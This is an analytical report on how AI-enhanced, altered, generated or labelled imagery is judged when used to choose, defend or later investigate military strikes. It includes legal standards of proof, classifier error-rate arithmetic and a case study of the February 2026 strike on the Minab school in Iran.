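# Evidentiary standards for AI-processed imagery used to justify military strikes

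## How AI-processed pictures enter the record of a strike

AI-processed imagery is any photograph, video or satellite picture that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has enhanced, altered, generated or interpreted. Armed forces consult such pictures when choosing what to attack. Governments publish them to defend strikes that have drawn criticism, and courts and commissions of inquiry may study them years later to decide whether a strike was lawful. Evidentiary standards are the rules and practices that determine how good a picture must be before someone relies on it for any of these purposes.

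Early in the war between Israel and Hamas, most misleading war pictures were still real footage, either recycled or wrongly captioned. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) contrasts that period with the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which fabricated satellite images and fake drone footage often reached millions of people and official accounts openly shared false material.

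### What AI does to a picture

Enhancement is processing meant to make a real image clearer, such as sharpening, noise removal or enlargement. It includes super-resolution, in which a model adds estimated detail to produce more pixels than the sensor recorded. In March 2026, a crisp photograph circulated of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man moments after parachuting from his jet. The event appears to have been real, because a video showed the same scene and satellite imagery confirmed the location. But Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) reported in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had found an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph. The crisp version carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies pictures made with Google's AI, and showed the pilot with only four fingers on each hand.

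Alteration changes part of a real picture. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March, social media users shared an altered picture showing an enormous blaze. The original, which AFP also traced, shows the same view with a far smaller fire and a thinner column of smoke.

A generated image, or the generated part of one, is a model's output and contains no sensor measurements. The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted AI-generated satellite pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. The post drew almost a million views. Making such a picture takes little skill. In July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that produced artificial satellite images at the click of a button, then withdrew it a day later. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) included a generated example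 showing several fires on and around Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal.

AI can also interpret a picture without changing its pixels, usually by drawing a box around an object and adding a label such as "launcher". MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, China, uses AI to catalogue activity at US bases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that the company shared the number and types of aircraft massing at air bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The US military does similar work with Maven, whose imagery side has been run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) since 2023. According to the NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven automatically detects, identifies and characterises objects in pictures and video. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the NGA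 said the agency now puts a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (short for geospatial intelligence) around every product that AI makes. The border helps the officer who receives the product, but not a member of the public who later sees a cropped copy with an arrow on it.

These categories overlap, especially enhancement and generation. Whoever sharpened the photograph of the pilot may have wanted only a clearer face, but the model also fabricated a hand. IPTC's *Media Topic NewsCodes* (2024), a vocabulary from the news industry's technical standards body, separates the two by the tool used. A picture sharpened by an algorithm that leaves the main content unchanged gets one label. A picture corrected with a generative model gets the label for editing with generative AI, which also covers pictures to which a model has added new objects.

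A processing step can also mislead the person or program that interprets the picture next. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an AI-processed frame from a genuine video went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the frame mistook the phone for a weapon. An analyst or object-labeling software could similarly mistake a tripod or a length of pipe in a sharpened drone image for a weapon.

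### Who has to be convinced, and when

The party that bears the burden of proof has to make the case and loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a decision-maker may accept it. Both change as a picture passes from the operations room to the press conference and then to the inquiry.

| Use of the picture | Who judges it | Who carries the burden | How strong the proof must be |
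|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Commander, legal adviser, intelligence analysts | The attacker, who has to verify the target | "Reasonable certainty" is a common formula; no treaty puts a number on it |
| Defending the strike in public | Journalists, legislators, other governments, the public | No rule assigns it, though the government is the one making the claim | Nothing fixed |
| Answering for the strike later | Judges, commissions of inquiry, military investigators | The prosecution in a criminal trial; elsewhere it depends on the body | From "reasonable grounds to believe" in many UN inquiries to "beyond reasonable doubt" for a criminal conviction |

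Before a strike, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought and who and what may be attacked, requires the attacker to take feasible precautions. These are the practicable steps to verify a target and limit civilian harm. The duty appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that it is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty. The few people who judge the picture at this stage may have other intelligence to compare it with, but they often lack time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse.

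The enemy may also have fabricated the picture to deceive the force that relies on it. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, warns that synthetic satellite imagery could show deployments that never took place, while US military planners increasingly depend on openly available sources. Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful, as when the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over Normandy on D-Day to draw German forces away from the beaches. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, considers a newer form of deception, in which generative AI produces false radar, thermal or other signatures for the other side's machines to read. If the false data places a missile battery where civilians live, the deceived army may bomb them. Corn leaves open what precautions a force must take to establish the provenance of its targeting data (where the data came from and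 what has happened to it since).

Once a government defends a strike in public, it addresses a larger audience that knows far less. The government decides which picture to release and how sharp it will be, and it can keep the rest secret. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the *Guardian*, told the Reuters Institute that generated satellite images let state-aligned actors "cosmetically validate official accounts". The burden of proof can also fall on people who made no legal claim. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of small graves after the bombing of a school in Minab, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic, but by then, Rigot (2026) argues in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, the victims had been left to prove that their deaths and grief were real.

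Several kinds of organisation examine strikes afterwards. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) manual for investigators who work from public material, lists international and national war crimes bodies, commissions of inquiry, fact-finding missions and non-governmental organisations among its users. Under the protocol, they should distinguish "information" from "evidence", which is proof of facts used in an investigation or at a hearing. By that definition, a picture on a defence ministry's account is information and becomes evidence only when someone offers it to prove a fact.

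The law assesses a commander's decision to strike on what the commander knew, or should have found out, at the time. An investigator of that decision therefore needs the picture as it appeared on the commander's screen, including any labels the software had added. A version that a press office sharpened the next day may be poor evidence of why the strike went ahead, even if it is accurate.

### Authenticity, accuracy and relevance

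A picture is authentic if it is what its publisher says it is. It is accurate if it shows the scene correctly. It is relevant to a strike if, assuming it is genuine, it would help to justify the attack. A picture can easily have one of these properties without the others, but people argue about "fake" pictures as though the three were the same.

Footage from Syria with a caption placing it in Gaza fails on authenticity alone; every frame may be a faithful recording. Counsel's *Can't believe your eyes*, an article for barristers by contributors to a guide on such evidence, describes this kind of misattribution as the most common fault in online war imagery. The article also discusses a 2014 video in which a small Syrian boy appeared to rescue a girl from gunfire. The video was a real recording of a scene that a professional crew had staged in Malta.

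The photograph of the pilot in Kuwait has a different fault. Its caption was broadly right about the people and the place, but the hands were wrong, with a finger missing. That error matters little to someone checking whether a pilot came down in Kuwait, but anyone trying to identify him from his face should use the blurry original. Labels need to be accurate too. If software marks a water tanker as a missile launcher, the claim based on that label is false even though the underlying picture is sound.

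Relevance gets less attention than the other two, though assessing it requires no forensic analysis. Under IHL, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A sharp, genuine photograph of a rocket launcher in a schoolyard last spring does not establish that the school was a lawful target this autumn. Similarly, a genuine picture of a man holding a rifle at a wedding does not establish that he is a fighter. Relevance is often worth assessing first, because if a picture would not justify a strike even if genuine, there is little need to examine it forensically.

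Inauthentic imagery may still have evidential value, as Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray (2024) observe in *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery*, which introduces the guide for judges behind the *Counsel* article. For example, a forged photograph of a weapons store proves nothing about the store, but it may help to show who made the forgery and what they wanted others to believe.

The vocabulary varies between institutions. The Berkeley Protocol uses "veracity" for what this report calls accuracy and reserves "reliability" for whether something performs dependably. In court, "relevance" usually means any bearing on a fact in dispute, which is a much lower standard than justifying an attack.

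### Two opposite errors

The *Counsel* article warns that judges may unwittingly rely on manipulated material or discount real material as "potentially fake". It adds that lawyers may leave out good images for fear of a dispute over their authenticity. Within weeks during the war in Iran, some readers believed the *Tehran Times*'s false claim about the radar, and others dismissed the real photograph of the graves.

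Whether it is cautious to doubt a picture before a strike depends on what the picture shows. Doubting an image of a supposed weapons store protects civilians, but doubting an image of children in the yard next door may lead to their deaths. An officer who has learned to distrust everything could dismiss both images.

A legal system chooses between two kinds of error when it sets a standard of proof, because a higher standard lets in fewer false claims but keeps out more true ones. Criminal courts accept that tradeoff because the alternative is to imprison innocent people. A commission of inquiry that has to report on a pattern of attacks, and cannot jail anyone, has good reason to use a lower standard. Two careful bodies may therefore look at the same picture and reach different conclusions about a strike without either having made a mistake.

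### Where the rules come from

No single treaty or rule governs AI-processed strike imagery. States have mostly treated existing law as sufficient for military AI as a whole. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes a prevailing consensus among them that the UN Charter and IHL continue to apply throughout the life cycle of military AI. That consensus establishes which law binds the attacker, but not how much sharpening is acceptable in a target photograph or what obligations a ministry has to the public when it publishes one.

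The standard therefore has to come from several sources. IHL requires verification before an attack. Little law governs the public argument, and the best guidance there comes from the methods of journalists and open-source investigators, who establish facts from publicly available material. Courts and inquiries have their own rules of evidence, most of which predate the technology. For example, the Leiden Guidelines, which advise on digital evidence for international criminal courts, grew out of case law from before AI, as Faliq notes in *From Space to the Courtroom*. They treat a satellite image as authentic and reliable if an expert or witness corroborates it, and they do not automatically reduce its weight when nobody explains how it was made. That rule was tolerable when the image came from a satellite camera alone, but a super-resolution model can add details that were not in the original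 image, and a judge who does not know the method cannot tell which details were added.

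## Deciding before a strike whether the imagery is good enough

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The article does not mention imagery, so a commander can comply without any, but may breach it despite having an excellent image if nobody compared that image with the target file.

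What is feasible depends on the time, information and technical means available. Commanders who fire from far away usually rely on intelligence services, but they must still assess how reliable that intelligence is, according to a commentary on the Protocol cited by Völkerrechtsblog. The blog also cites the report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal. According to the report, commanders should run an intelligence system that collects and evaluates information about possible targets, and ensure that their forces use the available technical means to identify targets.

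Two other articles deal with doubt. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 sets a narrower rule for objects. If a building normally serves civilian purposes, as a school or a house does, and the attacker doubts whether the enemy is using it for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not. This presumption applies only if the attacker has a doubt, and an officer who finds a building listed in a database as part of a naval base may have none, even if the entry is ten years old.

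The United States and Iran signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty therefore binds none of the three states that began the Iran war as its main parties, so customary law has to supply the rules. The 2005 study of customary IHL by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets as Rule 16. Unlike the Protocol's, the study's rules contain no presumption for cases of doubt. Its commentary says only that an attacker must assess the indications carefully and may not automatically attack whatever looks dubious.

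American officials long rejected the presumption of civilian status. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Defense Department objected that Article 52 shifts the burden of establishing a building's use from the side that controls the building to the side that does not. The department's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The July 2023 revision requires decision-makers to presume that the law protects a person or object from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. That brings the US position much closer to the Protocol. But the Manual does not specify how strongly the information must indicate a military objective, and most of the argument about certainty is over that point.

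### How certain the attacker must be

Lawyers usually judge a targeting decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. The idea comes largely from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger could have looked real to him at the time. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar test in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that soldiers may not attack a person when it is unreasonable to believe, on the information available to them, that the person is a combatant.

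The test protects a commander who made an honest and reasonable mistake, but not one who failed to check the available information. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them from all sources. A satellite image that an officer could have opened in a minute is reasonably available, even if the officer never opened it.

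Governments differ over how much doubt an attacker may accept. The British declaration limits the presumption of civilian status to cases where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and adds that the presumption does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. Israel similarly applies the presumption only when doubt is significant, not when there is just a slight chance of error, according to the ICRC's study. US rules of engagement have commonly required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. President Obama's 2013 guidance required near certainty for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, but as policy rather than law.

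Scholars disagree along similar lines. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting calls for as much certainty as the attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, rather than the strict standard of a criminal trial. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), prefer a sliding scale, where the acceptable level of doubt depends on what the attacker stands to gain and what civilians stand to lose. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, was among the critics who argued that the older US Manual was wrong to deny the presumption.

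A sliding scale suits some decisions well. A crew that sees what looks like a rocket launcher about to fire cannot wait for another satellite pass without risking lives. The scale's weakness is that the attacker also estimates the military gain, and commanders who want to strike may overrate it. For a fixed building, though, the positions differ less than they seem to. A warehouse or barracks will usually still be there tomorrow, so the attacker loses little by checking for another day, and even a lawyer who favours the sliding scale should ask for strong evidence.

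In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) raise a different worry, that AI may change what counts as reasonable. If armed forces come to treat a thousand targets a day as normal, a commander who spends thirty seconds on each may look as careful as anyone else. They argue that the duties stay the same however fast the system runs. That seems right as law, but any test of reasonable conduct depends partly on what commanders ordinarily do.

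### Dates, sources and error rates

An officer receives an AI-interpreted image with a conclusion already attached, such as a box around a roof labeled "command post". A legal adviser who has only the image and the label has little basis for disagreeing. Several other facts make a real review possible, and an adviser can ask for all of them without knowing how the model works.

The date is the easiest detail to ask for and perhaps the most useful. The image and its label have separate dates. Software may draw a new box on yesterday's satellite image but take the box's label from a database entry that nobody has reviewed in years.

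Target files become outdated as sites change use. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agency holds 1,000 target files, all correct when created, and 1% of the sites change use each year. If the agency updates nothing and no site changes back, 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 904, of the files will be correct after ten years. About 96 will be wrong, even if no analyst has made an error and no enemy has hidden anything. Some of those 96 sites will have become schools or clinics, while others will be empty or have a new military use. A force that attacked 100 of the 1,000 sites at random would expect nine or ten of its files to be wrong.

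Regular review limits the number of wrong files. On the same invented figures, an agency that rechecked every file after three years would have about 30 wrong files in 1,000 just before the review, and about 49 if it waited five years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains target data for the US military, has an internal requirement to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, according to a former DIA analyst whose account Woodcock and Dorsey describe.

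The adviser should also ask whether the picture came from a military satellite, a drone, an ally, a commercial supplier or a social media account. The adviser should then ask whether another model sharpened the picture before the classifier labelled it.

Error rates need more care because people usually quote the wrong figure. In another invented example, a classifier searches a district of 10,000 buildings, of which 2% are military. It identifies 95% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

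| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Although this system is 95% accurate, only 190 of the 680 buildings it flagged (about 28%) are military. Civilian buildings outnumber military ones by 49 to 1 in this district, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. No published position on certainty would allow an attack on a building that is more likely than not to be civilian, so a flag from this system can only be a reason to look further.

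The same classifier does much better where targets are common. In a compound where half the buildings are military, 95% of its flags would be right. An adviser therefore needs to know where the developers tested the system and how that place compares with the one under attack. For 90% of the flags in the original district to be right, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% without missing more military buildings. The confidence score beside the box often measures how closely an object resembles the model's training examples and may not account for how rare such objects are locally, so it does not solve the problem.

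In practice, the error rate depends partly on how much time analysts have for review. Perez (2026), in *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, cites reports that Israeli soldiers in Gaza sometimes had only 20 seconds to validate a target. At that speed, one analyst could review all 680 flagged buildings in less than four hours. At ten minutes per building, the review would take 113 hours of work, and finishing it by morning would require a team of analysts.

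### Independent confirmation and other explanations

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose another source, with the same invented error rates, examines the 680 flagged buildings. It would also flag about 180 of the military ones and about 25 of the civilian ones, so 88% of the buildings flagged by both checks would be military. But if both systems take their labels from the same outdated database, they will tend to be wrong about the same buildings, and their agreement will add almost no evidence.

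A second check by a person can fail for the same reason. Völkerrechtsblog describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment or that of other experts. An analyst who sees the label first may mistake a courtyard for a parade ground. It would be better to show a recent image without the label to someone who has not seen the file and ask what the building appears to be. The adviser can also have staff check the coordinates against public maps and websites, and against the no-strike list, which records hospitals, schools and other places that forces should not attack.

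None of these problems requires AI. Before the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, US forces followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours, believing that its driver worked with the local branch of Islamic State. The video was genuine, but analysts thought the containers they saw men loading into the car held explosives. The containers probably held water. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children.

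Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication failures. According to his review, the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. He recommended that future strike teams include people assigned to challenge the prevailing interpretation. A sharper picture would have shown the containers more clearly, but not what was in them. An adviser in the room needed to ask whether the man's day would have looked any different on video if he were innocent.

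### The target file for the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in Iran's southern Hormozgan province. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible. Outside experts used video and fragments to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile.

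Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, reports at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Woodcock and Dorsey give the same death toll, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, while Amnesty International reported more than 100 children killed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), published a month after the strike, put the toll at more than 165 children, teachers and parents. A July letter from UN special rapporteurs to Israel, published by OHCHR (2026), cites at least 168 deaths.

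The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded from satellite imagery that the wall separating the school from the rest of the compound was built between February and September 2016. Just Security, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. In those years the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had also been online for years before the strike.

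The DIA's target data still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that data to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against current imagery. According to *New York Times* reporting that Völkerrechtsblog cites, officers who receive outdated DIA information should consult NGA imagery before a strike. Investigators were also examining the NGA's role.

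The decisive evidence at Minab was a label in a database, and the officers seem to have relied on it without looking at a recent image. Good images existed, and some were publicly available online. No report so far has attributed the mistake to a fake, blurred or wrongly sharpened image. The United States made a comparable mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

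The former analyst said in a Sky documentary that staff who maintained the target databases routinely warned their seniors about records that had gone years without review. He said analysts had fully developed very few of the hundreds of thousands of potential Iranian targets, and that leaders considered this level of upkeep acceptable. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite reports that concerns about the school's classification had come up years earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that officials directly blamed this decision for the strike.

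These accounts come from unnamed officials and one former employee, and describe different kinds of warnings. A general warning that the database was becoming outdated should have led planners to check every older entry. A specific warning about the school would be far more damaging, but only if it reached somebody who could have taken the building off the list, which nobody has publicly shown.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not verified it sufficiently, according to a Reuters story carried as Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). This differs from the account involving an old database entry. The two could both be true if planners received a report about a commander and then looked up the compound in the DIA's data, but no one has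 publicly reconciled them. The difference matters because targeting one man requires different checks from attacking a naval base.

### What AI had to do with Minab

US officials have confirmed that their forces used AI in the Iran campaign to process intelligence and help analysts find possible targets. News reports say that Maven, the military's AI targeting platform, ran with Anthropic's language model Claude, and that together they also generated target recommendations. It is not established that Maven processed the entry for this building, that any model recommended it, or that an officer accepted such a recommendation.

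According to press accounts, an internal US report said the technology did not cause the misidentification, which it called a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Just Security reports that officials thought an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely, but investigators were looking into the possibility. Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

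All of these denials come from parties with something to lose, but they fit the known facts reasonably well. The wrong label was years old and came from a database that people were supposed to maintain, and a planner working from a paper file could have made the same mistake.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that "human error" is too simple a description when software selects and arranges what the human sees. Just Security similarly argues that if Maven took in the old DIA codes without checking them, it may have made an outdated entry look like a confident analytical finding. Woodcock and Dorsey go further and treat Minab as an example of how AI spreads bad data quickly and leaves less time to catch it. Their general argument is persuasive, but Minab supports it only if the entry passed through Maven. A log tracing the building's entry from the DIA's database to the strike, including the date of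 any image on the officer's screen, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Public figures for the speed of targeting differ. Völkerrechtsblog reports nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours during recent operations, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. They add that the Pentagon hopes to reach 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave a single reviewer 3.6 seconds for each. Even at the lowest figure, staff probably had little time per target once the war had begun. But the school was a fixed site struck in the opening wave, and the attackers chose when the war would start, so it is hard to see why planners could not have checked it beforehand.

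### Whether the strike broke the law

Just Security's analysis in March separated questions that commentators often conflate. Under the principle of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at military objectives, and the school was not one. On that view, the strike broke the rule whatever the officers believed. The United States reads the rule more leniently, accepting an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Under that reading, the strike's legality also depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the file.

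Failing to verify a target is itself a violation. Just Security found it difficult to reconcile the use of years-old data with the duty to do everything feasible to verify, because the site was fixed and unclassified imagery showed its new use. Amnesty International concluded that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions, and Perez reached much the same view. Journalists identified the school from open sources, which is a strong argument that the military could have done so too. The journalists had some benefit of hindsight because they knew which building to look at, but the planners also knew this once they had drawn up its coordinates.

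Legal review did not solve the problem and, according to Just Security, could not have done so in the form it probably took. A military lawyer who receives the DIA's classification as fact will correctly conclude that a naval building is a lawful target. The legal analysis is useful only if the lawyer first asks how old the classification is.

The inquiry also has to establish whether operators could have stopped the later missiles. Just Security reports three hits and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned parents to collect them. The UN mission found that missiles had hit the school twice with a brief interval between them, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). If operators could see the result of the first hit in time to redirect or abort the next missile, the duty to call off an attack applied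 to them. If they had programmed the whole sequence in advance, the inquiry has to ask whether they could feasibly have planned a pause.

Iran also had a duty to keep civilians away from military objectives, and Perez argues that it breached this duty by keeping a school beside an active naval base. The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, also raises the question of why Iran would put a school there. This may affect how people judge Iran, but under the Protocol a defender's violation does not release the attacker from the duty to verify.

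Whether the strike was a war crime is much more contested. Just Security and Perez both doubted in the spring that it was. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and attacking civilian objects is a crime under it only if the attack on them is intentional. Officers who thought they were hitting a naval building would not meet that requirement, however careless they were. Just Security thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

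The UN mission disagreed and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the intended building, and it found no evidence of military use of the school. It considered the failure to update the intelligence to go beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

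Much depends on whether recklessness is enough to make an attack "wilful". The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter, though neither the United States nor Iran has joined that treaty. The label "indiscriminate" is also hard to apply to a precision strike. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, initial investigations indicate that the school was the direct object of the attack. Firing precisely at an unverified building is arguably still a failure to aim at a military objective, but the mission needed to make that case carefully.

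Several lawyers thought the UN fact-finding mission had not made a convincing case. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, wrote that it could have said more to do so, and an Opinio Juris article used the word "unconvincing" in its title, *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The legal debate continued in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, returned to the evidence on whether the attack violated IHL. Just Security published the second part of their analysis, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), a day later.

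The mission's finding of recklessness depends heavily on whether the warnings reached the commanders who approved the target. The finding is much easier to defend if those commanders knew that the Iranian files were unreliable and went ahead to save time. If the warnings stopped several levels below them, negligence better describes their conduct.

### The Pentagon's inquiry

The military carried out the first two stages of its battle damage assessment of the Minab strike within a week, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. These stages cover basic questions such as whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target. In the next stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study satellite imagery and all other available intelligence to work out what happened. That stage almost always quickly follows a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it. One source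 told CNN that it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme.

The independent investigation began in March under Army Regulation 15-6, the procedure for a fact-finding inquiry ordered by a commander. Lawfare reports that a general outside the chain of command of those involved was leading it, and that an official described its task as finding out "how this mistake happened". Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. CENTCOM let only a few officers see the interviews, even though CNN's sources pointed out that commanders still attacking targets in Iran could have used them.

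The general's findings went to CENTCOM in April. An official attributed the further delay to the need to examine layers of mistakes that went back years. In June, Trump said that "nobody" intentionally attacked a girls' school, and cited an investigation. As of that month, according to Airwars, the government had formally said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base, and had not officially admitted civilian harm. In July, the Defense Department said only that the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon later moved the inquiry to a higher level. It had still not released any findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

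## Judging a picture a government publishes to defend a strike

The Pentagon has published almost nothing to explain the strike on Minab. After other strikes, governments have posted a picture within hours, and judging it requires knowing what the government has to show under two bodies of law. IHL governs whom and what a force may attack. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force abroad at all, and a state that strikes another country without its consent usually claims self-defence. A picture can support a claim under one and have no bearing on the other. For example, a clear photograph of a missile battery may show that the battery was a military objective, but not that its owner had attacked anyone.

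### What a state has to tell the Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs" and requires states to report what they do in self-defence "immediately" to the Security Council. They normally do this by letter to the Council's president, according to the reference work *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*.

*The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green, 2015) examined 200 reports from 1998 to 2013 and concluded that the letter need only give notice, without any evidence. Only 26% of the reports ran to three pages or more. Three mentioned proportionality, one of the legal conditions for self-defence, and only one made a real attempt to show that the state had met it. Eritrea's 1998 report on its war with Ethiopia was among the longest at 11 pages, but it had only one line on Eritrea's own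 military response. Some scholars argue that states must include supporting evidence. Green finds no such requirement in the text, though he sees good policy reasons for fuller reports.

Governments seem to read Article 51 the same way. De la Fuente (2021), in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico*, summarised a meeting where participants noted that the article is "not prescriptive" about what the letters should contain. Mexico warned that they could become "blank cheques" for the use of force. *O dever de comunicar ao conselho de segurança*, a study of the reporting duty, proposes that each letter should at least refer to Article 51, explain how the state met the conditions for self-defence, and include whatever else the Council would need to act. Outsiders could at least compare a published picture with such an account.

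International humanitarian law requires an attacker to verify the target, but no general rule obliges the attacker to publish the evidence it used. Governments have some good reasons for secrecy, since a picture can reveal how much detail a satellite can capture or where an informant was standing. Just Security, in an analysis of Israel's targeted killings after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, accepted that it is difficult to draw definitive conclusions about individual strikes without the intelligence behind them. A government's silence therefore doesn't show that a strike was unlawful, but people outside the government shouldn't be persuaded by evidence they can't see.

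### Satellite images in the Oil Platforms case

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, over American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The ICJ's judgment, *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), is still the most useful guide to how a court treats pictures that a state offers in its own defence.

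On 16 October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag. Three days later, US warships attacked Iran's Reshadat oil platforms. The United States said that Iran had fired the missile from the Fao peninsula, which Iranian forces had captured from Iraq. It gave the International Court of Justice satellite or aerial images of four alleged launch sites, along with an expert's report. Iran's experts replied that the installations looked nothing like a normal site for that type of missile. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile.

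The ICJ put the burden of proof on the United States, so the American claim would fail if the evidence was insufficient to establish that Iran had fired the missile. The judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired it. Even with help from both sides' experts, they did not find the images "sufficiently clear" to show that Iran had launch equipment at Fao.

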